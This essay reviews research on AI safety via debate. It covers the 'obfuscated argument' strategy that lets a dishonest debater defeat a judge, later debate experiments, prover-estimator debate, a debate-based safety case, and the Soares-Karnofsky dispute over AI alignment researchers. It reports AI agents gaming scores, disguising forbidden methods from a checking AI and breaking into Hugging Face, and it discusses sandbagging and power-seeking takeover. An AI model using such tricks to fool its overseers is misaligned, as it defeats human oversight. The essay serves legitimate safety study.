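*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) rests the method on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and treats this as an empirical question, so experiments could count against debate. In 2020 Christiano and Beth Barnes, who had run human debates at OpenAI, reported a way for liars to win and changed their research plans because of it. Later experiments went better for debate, but mostly on questions where that way of lying would be hard to use.

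### What the proponents said would count against debate

A counting problem shows why theorists had hopes for debate. Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a million, and Bob says she is wrong. The judge can check whether a single number is prime but can't count them all. So Alice also has to say how many there are below 500,000. If her total is wrong, she must be wrong about at least one half of the range, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half, Bob chooses again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge checks. Alice therefore can't win with a false total, even though the judge follows only one short line of argument.

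Irving and colleagues show that debate between perfect players could settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class that includes perfect play in many board games. They treat this result as an analogy, because human judges make mistakes and trained models won't play perfectly.

Irving and colleagues also described how debate could fail with human judges. A judge might hold a false belief so firmly that no honest argument could change it. The judge's opinion might also keep swinging to whoever spoke last, even at the end of the debate. Experimenters can detect these swings by asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. Debaters might also plead ignorance so often that debate becomes useless. An honest plea of ignorance on a particular question does little harm, but Irving and colleagues thought successful lies could be disastrous.

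The first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used as its judge a small image classifier trained to recognize handwritten digits from a few pixels. Two programs that could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. With six random pixels, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time. With six pixels chosen by the debaters, the honest program won 88.9% of the time when the dishonest program had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% when the dishonest program could change its answer during the debate.

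In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Amanda Askell then proposed experiments with people in all three roles. They suspected that debate would help judges above some threshold of ability and mislead judges below it, but they didn't know which side people fall on. They would be less confident if people who judge well in one subject turned out to judge badly in another, because there would then be little reason to trust them with new arguments from highly capable AIs.

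Irving and Askell worried most about an experiment that wrongly favored debate. An honest debater might win because the opponent is a poor liar, because the judge notices hesitation, or because the false answer is implausible. They therefore wanted practiced liars, written transcripts and plausible false answers. They also wanted questions whose full justification is too long for the debate, since otherwise the honest side could write out the proof. Because they expected alignment to become harder as AI advances, they thought a negative result might be easier to believe than a positive one.

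In one of their informal trials, on a question in theoretical computer science, even the layperson who was present for the debate believed the liar. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater didn't notice. In the next trial, they let the judge ask questions throughout, and every judge identified the honest debater. Neither the 2018 paper nor the 2019 one says how accurate judges would have to be.

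### A target of 90%

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that in the second half of 2019 their team at OpenAI aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes with a debate. They wanted honesty to have an obvious advantage, not a small statistical edge. They said a negative result would ideally be a precise problem that showed why debate can't work for some class of questions. Failing that, it could be one question on which a particular dishonest strategy reliably wins.

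The questions came from a book of physics puzzles. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because the floating ice displaces its own weight in water. The team chose questions that the debaters understood thoroughly and that intelligent judges often got wrong.

The experimenters first planned to compare debate with two baselines: the accuracy of judges who had seen nothing, and the accuracy of judges who had seen one explanation that might be right or wrong. The second is close to what researchers now call consultancy. They moved away from this plan partly because debates still didn't work reliably, even with able, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.

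The liars often used evasion to avoid being caught. When an honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice varied in density, the liar pretended not to understand and replied with a question. The team therefore made the rules stricter. Each side now made a few short claims, the other side raised objections, and the next round dealt with only one disputed objection. This narrowed the debate, as in the counting example.

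Liars then used ambiguous wording and later claimed to have meant whatever suited them. The team responded by letting debaters question a copy of their opponent from earlier in the debate, which wouldn't know what had happened since. People can't be copied, so in one version a teammate who had read only the earlier part answered instead. Liars now had to settle on one story early or risk contradicting themselves. The same kind of commitment had made lying harder in the digit experiment.

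### The arguments that defeated the honest side

These changes didn't help against obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a flaw that neither the judge nor the honest debater can locate. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, illustrate them with RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody has factored it. A test can prove that it has prime factors without finding any. A liar can deny this by picking some number X and claiming that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but if an honest debater could always tell which one, they could factor the number. Bob won the counting example because he knew which half of the range Alice had got wrong, but here the honest debater can only guess, and the judge almost always ends up examining a true claim.

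A version in formal logic makes the odds easy to calculate. To defend a false claim F, the liar picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, as far as either debater can tell, and asserts:

1. A
2. If A, then F

A liar can defend a false statement F with two claims that together imply it. Claim 1 is some statement A, and claim 2 is "if A, then F". If A is false, only claim 1 is false, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. If A is true, only claim 2 is false. So exactly one claim is false, and nobody in the debate knows which. The liar can defend each claim with two more of the same kind, which gives four claims, one of them false. After ten such divisions there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks 100 of them at random has about a 10% chance of finding the false one.

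In the physics debates, liars used a looser form of this trick. They chose a subclaim that supported their answer and sounded like something an honest expert would say. The subclaim would probably be true if their answer was right, and had about an even chance of being true if their answer was wrong. They then defended it with more subclaims of the same sort. After enough repetitions, they either happened to be defending something true or had accumulated enough false assumptions to support their answer easily. Barnes and Christiano thought liars could do this for every physics question they were studying.

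They found no good rule for judges to follow. If judges accept an argument until someone finds its flaw, the dishonest debater wins. If judges reject long arguments because they probably contain an error somewhere, the dishonest debater can also defeat honest arguments, which were often just as long. Two honest arguments each had around 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out. Judges would often have needed to be at least 99% sure about a single step to side with the honest debater. If an argument depends on 30 independent steps, being 99% sure of each makes the conclusion only 74% certain, and being 98% sure of each makes it 55% certain.

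A reader suggested that each debater write out a whole argument beforehand and then quote the weak passages in the other's. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write down. The 2018 result promised much more because it assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano concluded that, with realistic debaters, people can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have the computing power to verify.

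This is close to the problem the team had said in advance would count as a negative result, but Barnes and Christiano don't report how often it fooled judges. When a reader asked whether they had checked if other experts could find the flaws in the dishonest arguments, the reply was "Not systematically". It was also unclear how much the trick added to the tactics liars already had in debates without the strict rules. The trick and its worked examples are strong evidence against a claim that debate can verify everything a model knows, but much weaker evidence about how often trained models would discover the trick and win with it.

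### Who changed their minds

Barnes and Christiano changed what they worked on. They had hoped debate could verify any conclusion supported by an argument that people can follow step by step, even if the whole argument was far too long to read. They came to think that many important decisions don't have arguments small or robust enough for this. An expert's confidence often comes from having seen many cases, and the expert may be unable to turn that experience into steps a layperson can check.

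They saw two ways forward. Researchers could find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably spot flaws, or they could find reasons to trust what a model has learned from data without verifying each conclusion by debate. They thought machine learning experiments and theory would help more with the second option than further debates between people would. Christiano's French experiment and ARC's work on the vault, both from 2021, also address when to trust what a model reports.

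They had been holding debate to a high standard. Barnes told AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, that the standard was to extract everything a model knows, or to create an overseer who knows it too. Other researchers wanted less from debate and reacted differently. In January 2021, shortly after the problem became public, one of them wrote in an essay, which also responded to Barnes, that debate was probably the most exciting existing direction in safety research. This was a considerable change from the writer's first impression.

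In July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, its program for aligning AI systems much smarter than people. Leike responded to the debate results in a comment on *linkpost introducing superalignment*, a forum discussion of the announcement. He wrote that he didn't understand why many people "updated so heavily" on obfuscated arguments. He had never seen a good reason to believe that debate and related methods would scale indefinitely, and he didn't expect obfuscated arguments to be a big obstacle for a while on some of the most important tasks, namely alignment research. The comment is listed under his name in the forum's collection of his posts, *All of janleike's Comments + Replies*.

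Another commenter in the same discussion, apparently Christiano (a participant attributes the comment's wording to "Paul"), wrote that debate is unlikely to scale indefinitely without major conceptual progress, and that obfuscated arguments are a big part of the obstacle. But the commenter had so far seen little sign that they were a practical problem for aligning modestly superhuman systems. The commenter also doubted that they had much influence on most people's research priorities, so Leike may have overestimated how many people had changed their minds.

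The two men agreed about most of this but had different goals. Barnes and Christiano had found evidence against the most ambitious claim about an oversight method, that it works without limit. Leike needed debate to work for the next few generations of models. Finding a strategy that defeats debate could greatly lower the confidence of someone who gave the unlimited claim a 60% chance, but someone who gave it 5% could lose at most five points, and might hardly change their estimate of whether debate will work for the next few generations.

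But the result is still relevant to Leike's goal. Human liars built these arguments, so the problem doesn't require superhuman debaters. Experts in alignment research may also rely on experience that they can't write out in steps. Leike suggested measuring whether a capable AI could get a harmful piece of work, such as code with a hidden flaw, past a motivated person who has the help of a similarly capable AI. That experiment could show how often obfuscation succeeds in the sort of work he wants AI to do.

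### Experiments with stories and contested facts

Researchers at New York University and Anthropic continued to work on debate. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman described their main project as debates between AIs, with a person as moderator. He hoped that whenever people relied on an answer, someone would have fully understood why it was correct. An obfuscated argument would prevent that understanding. Much of the experimental work used questions about stories that the judges hadn't read in full, and such questions are less likely to produce obfuscated arguments.

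The early results were discouraging. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had people who knew a story write arguments for a right and a wrong answer to a question about it. These arguments did not make judges more accurate, though selected passages from the story did. Adding counterarguments in a follow-up study didn't help either, and the researchers concluded that debate was not a helpful format for such questions. But these debates were very short, and the writers had no chance to press each other on specific points, as debaters do in the original proposal.

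*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used stronger debaters and longer exchanges. Michael recounts in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that they hired half of the university's debate team. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy, and they were better calibrated after debate. Michael took this as evidence for using debate on hard tasks once models argue well enough, though he cautioned that the study covered only one domain.

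An analysis of the judges' mistakes suggested that debate would work better with more skilled participants, while consultancy would work worse. In debate, 46% of the mistakes came from errors by the honest debater, which should become rarer with skill. In consultancy, 52% came from consultants hiding the relevant evidence, which should become more common with skill.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. When they optimized the debaters to be more persuasive, judges became better at identifying the truth. This result counts against the objection that debate works only because today's models are bad at arguing for false answers, at least over the range of ability tested. But the honest debater improved along with the dishonest one, so the result doesn't show what would happen if models'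 ability to argue for false answers grew faster than their ability to refute them.

| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | Accuracy with debate | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michael and colleagues | people | people | 84% | 74% with consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | language models | people | 88% | 60% without the story or a debate |
| Khan and colleagues | language models | weaker language models | 76% | 48% without the story or a debate |

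All three debate results are below the 90% target the OpenAI team set in 2019, though the comparison is rough because that team used harder questions and limited the judges' time. The abstracts of these studies compare protocols but give no accuracy below which the researchers would have become less hopeful about debate. The 84% result counted as a success because debate did better than consultancy, even though it would have been a failure under the 2019 target.

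The story questions also make lying difficult, because a single genuine quotation may settle the answer. Irving and Askell had wanted to avoid questions with such short proofs, which also make it hard to hide a flaw. A theorist who thinks obfuscated arguments are fatal to debate in the long run could have expected all three results in the table.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to defend a randomly assigned answer. Compared with the judge answering alone, debate helped on questions about a text that only the debaters could see, but results were mixed on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Stronger debaters improved the judge's accuracy, though less than in earlier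 work.

Irving and colleagues used debaters who know more than the judge as a stand-in for debaters who think better than the judge, since most AI systems in 2018 were still weaker than people. The mixed results come from tasks closer to the second case, so an optimist about debate should take them more seriously than another success on tasks where only the debaters can read the story. They are not a clear failure, however, because the judge models may have made poor use of the arguments.

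Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested whether debate helps judges who hold firm false beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people judged contested claims about COVID-19 after either a debate between two AI systems or one-sided advice from a single AI. Debate made judges about ten percentage points more accurate than the single adviser did. The gain was about 15 points for judges with mainstream beliefs but only about 5 for skeptical judges, who were more often wrong at the start. So honest arguments could shift some false beliefs, although Irving and colleagues had feared they might not.

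### A theoretical reply to obfuscation

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed new rules in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there.

This removes the need for the honest side to locate the flaw. In the RSA-2048 example, a dishonest prover again claims that there is no factor below X and none above it. An honest estimator can give each claim a 50% chance and add that if one is true, the other is false. This rejects the conclusion without saying where the error lies. To win, the prover would have to show which estimate is wrong, but it doesn't know where the factors are either. Barnes and Christiano had already used such conditional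 probabilities in their rules, but without a guarantee that the honest side could win with reasonable effort.

The new proof guarantees that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as the opponent. Under earlier rules, a liar could make the honest side solve a problem that no realistic computer could handle.

The main assumption is stability, meaning that the conclusion must not depend on very small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims. Otherwise, a dishonest estimator could attack a true claim by slightly lowering the probability of every step. If an argument has 1,000 true steps, and the estimator gives each one 99.9% and treats them as independent, the conclusion gets a probability of about 37%. The honest prover would then have to show that a particular 99.9% should have been 100%, which few judges could confirm. The theorem therefore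 covers questions that have a stable argument for the right answer. It also relies on judges correctly assessing the small claims where a debate ends.

Readers disagreed about how much the proof should change anyone's mind. One was impressed by it but thought it shouldn't much alter opinions on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts, and was more excited about experiments that would make debate work in practice. Another replied that the first reader might already have known that obfuscation need only cause true claims to lose, without letting false ones win. The second reader thought most other people who knew about the problem should change their minds significantly.

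If they are right about that, the remaining danger is that debate rejects many correct answers. This would be safer than being fooled, but developers might not use a method that can't confirm what their best models have worked out. The number of correct answers debate would reject depends on how often important questions have stable arguments, which the proof can't establish.

Experimenters could test how widely the theorem applies by taking questions that experts reliably answer correctly, having the experts or a model break the answers into steps, and lowering the probability of every step by one, two or five percentage points. The theorem would apply to a useful range of questions if most conclusions still held, but mainly to questions that are easier to verify if most did not. The two honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano published are not promising, because the largest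 disagreement about any final step was between roughly 100% and 96%.

A separate experiment would have to train provers and estimators, because the theorem shows that a winning honest strategy exists that needs only a reasonable amount of computing power, not that training will find it. Researchers could reward a prover for defending false claims with long arguments and check whether an estimator of the same size keeps beating it as both become more capable. If the estimator needed ever more computing power to keep up, the theorem would be less useful in practice, because either its assumptions would not hold or training would be missing the strategy it describes.

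### The evidence missing from a safety case

The UK AI Security Institute has set out what someone would need to show before trusting debate with a powerful system. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs depends on four claims:

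- Training has made the AI good at the debate game.
- An AI that is good at the debate game is mostly honest.
- It will not become much less honest while in use.
- The setting in which it works can tolerate some errors.

They call it a sketch because researchers would have to solve several open problems to make the argument convincing. The first claim requires a guarantee that training explores enough possible behavior. Without one, an AI that deliberately underperformed could hide its best dishonest arguments from the people training it. Judge accuracy in an ordinary debate experiment doesn't show whether this is happening, because a low rate of successful lies could mean either that lying is a losing strategy or that the AI hasn't yet tried its best lies.

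The debate experiments and the theorem about provers and estimators bear mostly on the second claim. To support it, researchers would need evidence that honesty wins on the kind of work the AI will do, including questions that involve long arguments and can't be settled by a quotation. They would also need to know how often people misjudge the small claims at the end of a debate, because training would reward the AI for exploiting any mistake people make consistently.

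The third claim depends on continuing to train the AI by debate while it works, since new research will raise questions unlike those it has seen before. The story experiments can't show whether this is enough to keep it honest, because people in them judge one fixed set of questions. Researchers would have to follow a model through a long project and occasionally check its reports against results they had obtained independently.

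The fourth claim determines how good the others have to be. A judge who is right 88% of the time accepts the wrong answer in about one debate in eight. A company may be able to tolerate this error rate if the errors are scattered across many small research tasks and other people repeat the important ones, but not if a single false result would lead it to release a dangerous model.

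## What theorists ask to see instead of oversight scores

A judge's accuracy or a PGR shows how well supervision worked on questions that somebody could already answer. Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect oversight to break down later, have mostly asked instead for evidence that researchers understand a model well enough to direct how it uses its knowledge, or to predict what the next model will do. Another kind of evidence, which Soares has discussed with Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, is whether AI systems can do good alignment research without becoming dangerous. By late 2026, several groups had assigned alignment research to AI systems.

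### Finding the knowledge inside a model

In his 2021 comments on Cotra's draft, Yudkowsky wrote that he would be more hopeful about any approach that used "anything other than an end-to-end black box". GPT-3 evidently contained a lot of medical knowledge, he wrote, but nobody knew where in the model it was or how to make the model apply it. People had to word their prompts so that good advice was the most likely continuation, and could still wonder whether GPT-3 was imitating an internet troll. He expected everyone to die if people still understood so little about AI when it became superhuman.

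A high sandwiching score wouldn't meet this request, because non-experts could get excellent advice by asking good questions and still have no idea how the model produced it. Yudkowsky also acted on his preference. Every year or two he asked Chris Olah, who studies the internals of neural networks, whether he had all the money he could use, and he told Open Philanthropy that he wished it could spend a billion dollars on such work.

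He didn't think that seeing inside a model would be enough. It would give "a couple of warning lights", which he expected to keep working for longer than warnings from a model's behavior. An AI needs more skill to hide its thoughts from people who can inspect them than to manipulate its operators through what it says and does, because the intention to hide those thoughts might show up too. But he feared that companies in a race would see the warnings and carry on. Hubinger wanted to use the same tools earlier, to design training that never produces a deceptive model, because he thought people had already lost if a model was trying to trick the tools. Cotra worried that selecting models that look good to today's tools would make those tools more likely to fail.

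Yudkowsky named no result that would count as success. Researchers could try to locate a model's medical knowledge, make the model use it and have clinicians check the advice, but he didn't say how good the advice would have to be. Later evidence is not very encouraging, because methods that try to read the truth from a model's internal state did relatively poorly in Anthropic's honesty experiments. These results count against those methods, but only slightly against Yudkowsky, who never claimed the problem was easy.

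### Predicting the next model

Soares was more specific when Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, asked him what alignment results would impress him. He named a "specific, comprehensive understanding of models", which researchers could demonstrate by precisely predicting the next generation's capabilities and quirks before running it. A simple theory of how to aim a mind at a goal would also impress him, though he doubted that anyone had time to develop one. He expected much interpretability work to fall far short of this standard, and he warned that real understanding might help people make AI more capable before it helped them align AI.

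As Bensinger paraphrases him, Soares thinks people lack the kind of knowledge about neural networks that lets an engineer predict how a system will behave outside the conditions in which anyone has observed it, though he doesn't claim they know nothing. Nobody had predicted the specific abilities of new models or the specific ways to exploit them. Nor had anyone learned a better algorithm from a network and then written it by hand. He illustrates this last point with the researcher Neel Nanda, who worked out how a small network does modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. People would have learned a new algorithm from that network if nobody had already known it.

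Soares's test has a practical advantage over most of the others in this dispute, because researchers have to write down their forecast before they see the result. But it still needs a comparison, because anyone can extend a benchmark trend without understanding the models. To show understanding, a forecast would have to beat the forecasts of people who know only how earlier models scored, and it would have to cover things that no trend line includes, such as a new way of cheating.

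Two studies from 2026 suggest how hard it is to predict what AI agents will do. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better weak-to-strong methods, and none of the researchers foresaw how the agents would cheat. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues polled twelve collaborators before running an experiment with research agents. Ten correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't. But nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, and the agents didn't. The forecasters relied on their experience with AI systems, which evidently helps predict some quirks but not others. Neither study tested whether knowledge of a model's internals would have helped more.

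### Why useful research might require a dangerous AI

Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that AI companies, not only Leike, expect to hand much of their safety research to AI systems. Soares thinks this plan has a serious problem, which he explained to Karnofsky in late 2022. Karnofsky (2023) summarizes their exchange in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*. Soares reviewed the summary and broadly endorsed its account of his views.

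They agree that an AI is dangerous if it has the power to overthrow people, pursues aims that help with almost any goal (such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off), and doesn't reliably avoid obviously terrible actions, such as releasing a bioweapon. They also agree that developers would probably produce such an AI if they rewarded ever more creative and ambitious results. The AI would learn to pursue those generally useful aims, and to avoid terrible actions only where its overseers would notice.

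Karnofsky therefore proposed much gentler training. Developers would train a model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3 to predict text, then use about ten episodes of reinforcement learning to make it act exactly like a particular alignment researcher, called Alice. Both men accept that a perfect imitation of Alice would be safe. If such training had at least a 20% chance of producing a safe and powerful AI, Karnofsky would consider it a real possibility that the first powerful systems turn out safe by luck. If the chance were 10% or less, he would conclude that people need a big advance, for instance in interpretability or training methods.

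Soares expected even this training to go wrong, for the following reasons:

1. Research that matters eventually reaches a point where no earlier example shows what to do next. Alice may have decoded every neuron in a network and now has to work out how they fit together.
2. To get any further, the AI has to do what Alice does at such moments. She asks what she is really trying to achieve, seeks a more general understanding and finds ways around obstacles. An AI without these habits would make moves that look like hers but lead nowhere, such as decoding the first neuron again.
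3. These habits help with almost any goal, and human writing is full of them. A model therefore picks them up fairly early, and they carry over well to new situations. If it applies them badly, it can notice that it is getting nowhere and adjust.
4. Avoiding terrible actions in every situation takes much more training to learn. Alice doesn't murder people to fund her research, but someone who secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips wouldn't either, because it would be a bad plan. A model can predict what she does without learning her scruples, and nothing later corrects the mistake.
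5. An AI that keeps asking what it is really trying to achieve may change its mind about the answer, as reflective people do. It then pursues its new goals with the same habits, including the habit of removing obstacles.

On this view, the AI becomes dangerous before it becomes safe, unless it never becomes useful. Soares was about 85% confident of this, but he said his wider pessimism didn't depend on it, because he saw several other ways for AI to end in disaster.

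Karnofsky found the argument plausible but thought Soares was overconfident. He could imagine an AI that was stupid in many ways, did little of this reflection and still produced excellent alignment research. He suspected this was their most important disagreement, because if he came to think that good research required so much reflection, he would find it much less plausible that the AI would stay safe. One researcher who commented on the exchange took a position in between, saying that in their experience research does require stepping back to ask why one wants something, but that finding useful partial models of a problem takes up more of the work.

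Soares said his confidence came from imagining a game in which he names a way the AI could go wrong once it is in use, and his opponent names a training example that would have corrected it. Soares then suggests a subtler failure, and so on. Both he and Karnofsky expected to win, and Soares admitted that it was hard to agree on whose moves were less plausible. They looked instead for things they might observe.

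### The observations they settled on

Karnofsky proposed that Soares should change his mind if AI systems do some really useful alignment research despite some combination of three circumstances:

- Developers trained the systems in roughly the way they did in early 2023, by text prediction with some RLHF on top. Karnofsky allowed for about as much change as between the original GPT-3 and Bing Chat.
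- At least some of the systems still seem silly in important ways. They might reason badly about fairly easy subjects, or show little sign of reflecting on their goals.
- "We're all still here".

Karnofsky also defined "really useful" to mean that an AI, or an easily identified group of AIs, is roughly the top contributor to a paper about as impressive for its time as the 20th percentile of a list he gave. The list includes Redwood Research's work on how a language model identifies the indirect object of a sentence, ARC's report on the vault and the diamond, several of Anthropic's interpretability papers, a paper by Collin Burns and some theoretical essays from online forums. Producing papers that only resemble these wouldn't count, and neither would success that felt like "a weird trick". The work had to show that the AI could wrestle with the alignment problem and go beyond what people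 already knew. He didn't claim that producing many such papers would make anyone safe.

He wrote that his own view should change if AI were doing other research very well but such work was noticeably missing. In that scenario, people would be using AI heavily in research and engineering, and AIs would fairly often be lead authors of work about as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature*.

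Under these two conditions, neither man has to change his mind if AI systems do no impressive research of any kind. Karnofsky also didn't specify a date, a judge or a size for either change of mind. He wrote that he would ask Soares to name the least impressive result that would change his mind, but the summary doesn't include an answer.

Soares was less hopeful about getting a clear signal. Many people had placed their hopes in alignment research that he considered obviously hopeless, so he and Karnofsky might disagree about what the same AI-written paper showed. Karnofsky agreed that if he found the papers impressive and Soares didn't, each would think that events had supported his view, or at least not counted against it.

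To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose Soares is 85% confident in his view and thinks a clear success has a 10% chance of occurring if he is right and a 50% chance if he is wrong. Seeing one should lower his confidence to 53%. If he can observe only that other people are impressed, he might put the chance of that at 40% if he is right and 50% if he is wrong, and his confidence should fall only to 82%.

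### AI systems as alignment researchers in 2026

Wen and colleagues used nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to search for better weak-to-strong methods. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of at most 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

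That figure comes from one set of questions about which chat answers people prefer, and from two small models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method also worked on mathematics, with a PGR of 0.94, but less well on code, with a PGR of 0.47. Their second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the gain was half a point, which could easily be noise.

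The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so the 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated. Some cheated by changing one answer at a time and watching the score to learn the correct label. On code, agents bypassed both the weak teacher and the strong student by running the programs they were supposed to judge. The researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used the newer Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small models, including deception, flattery and power seeking. For each behavior, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and tried to raise the model's scores on several benchmarks. The agents' best methods also helped on a benchmark the agents had not seen, in simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as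 large. An earlier version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the new title narrows the claim.

The agents beat the best ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures the researchers had worked on. But each researcher had at most eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it performed, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

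They also ran an early test that resembles oversight more closely. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit, while the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

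Kirgis and colleagues set a different task, with no score to improve. They took the main research question from each of two unpublished papers and gave it to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how people can control them, a topic close to alignment. The other was about how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. Each paper's original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

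Both papers failed clearly, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The twelve collaborators' median forecast had been a 30% chance of a weak acceptance or better. The agents handled all the engineering, and their first ideas closely resembled the human authors' ideas. But the agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests that couldn't have shown whether those ideas worked. When AI reviewers criticized the work, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking it. Both runs ended with more than half of their model budget unspent. A further run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same ways.

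Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had their own answers to the questions. Still, the contrast with Chen and colleagues is informative because both studies used Opus 4.8. The model did well when it received benchmark feedback on its progress after each attempt, and badly when it had to judge its progress itself.

### Whether Soares should have changed his mind

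Wen and colleagues' agents come close to being the top contributors to a piece of alignment research. People chose the problem and how to score it, and gave each agent a vague starting direction. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, considers proposing directions the only meaningful part people played in the research. Even that part may be shrinking, since Chen and colleagues found that starting the agents from a human researcher's idea made them no more successful. But people designed the experiments with AI researchers, which are much of what makes both papers interesting. The agents have a stronger claim to being the top contributors to the individual methods.

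Those methods don't look as impressive as the papers on Karnofsky's list. For one of the best, with a PGR of 0.93, the agent combined known techniques, including one Burns had developed earlier that searches the strong model's internal activations for a direction that separates true from false. In the later study, 98% of the methods against flattery followed one approach from the existing literature. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel, the agents produced more unusual ones, and the winners got higher novelty scores than the human ideas. One winner did much better than the usual methods in simulated conversations, and the other did worse.

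Wen and colleagues write that their agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with, which sounds much like Karnofsky's weird trick. Chen and colleagues' methods carried over better, but they say their approach doesn't cover problems where no benchmark measures success, such as eliciting a model's hidden knowledge. That problem is the subject of ARC's report, which is on Karnofsky's list. Anthropic says the weak-to-strong result is "certainly not a sign" that its models are general-purpose alignment scientists.

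The persona question came closest to a direct test, and the agent failed it. It did find one result that interested the human authors. Although training a model on harmful advice can make it behave badly in general, training it only on the style of a badly behaved model did not. In the rest of the run, the agent rarely reconsidered what its experiments were for, which fits Soares's picture of an AI that acts like a researcher but makes no progress. This also fits the simpler explanation that current models aren't good enough yet, so it only weakly supports his view.

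The condition about training has become harder to apply. Karnofsky imagined a little reinforcement learning on top of text prediction. A later reviewer of the exchange said reinforcement learning looks more important since the success of o1 and o3, OpenAI's reasoning models. Read strictly, the condition probably no longer holds. But its purpose was to test Soares's claim about what happens by default, which could still be true if developers found a special remedy for the problem he describes. More reinforcement learning aimed at results isn't such a remedy, and both men thought it made the danger worse. If models trained that way did excellent alignment research safely, Soares would have more reason to change his mind. Companies' extensive alignment training gives him a better reason not to, because it might be part of a remedy.

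Current systems easily meet the condition about silliness. The persona agent planned 42 hours of open exploration but stopped after five, and both agents wrote papers over the conference's page limit.

Humanity has also survived so far, but the record is only partly reassuring. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. The Hindustan Times article *‘Significant loss of control’* lists this among several such incidents that year. Those agents weren't doing alignment research, and the harm was limited. In a study of agents that were doing alignment research, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, including some where the agent planned to disguise a forbidden method from the AI that checked its proposals. Soares could reasonably call this a mild case of an AI removing an obstacle. Kirgis and colleagues found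 no significant cheating of this kind.

By late 2026, most of the surrounding circumstances were in place, at least loosely, but none of these studies clearly contains the research that was supposed to be surprising. Soares has some reason to be less confident than in 2023, because AI agents now do a useful part of alignment work without obvious signs of the habits he described. He has little reason yet to give up his main claim, which is about the part they still do badly.

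### Whether Karnofsky should have changed his

Karnofsky's condition requires AI systems to be impressive scientists outside alignment. An experiment that ran from August to November 2026 gives a mixed picture. Nearly a thousand AI agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks and founded a journal in which agents were authors, editors and reviewers, according to *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site. Two AI judges compared 202 of the studies with recent preprints by people, without knowing which were which:

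| Score out of 10 | AI agents | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experimental rigor | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Claims match the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

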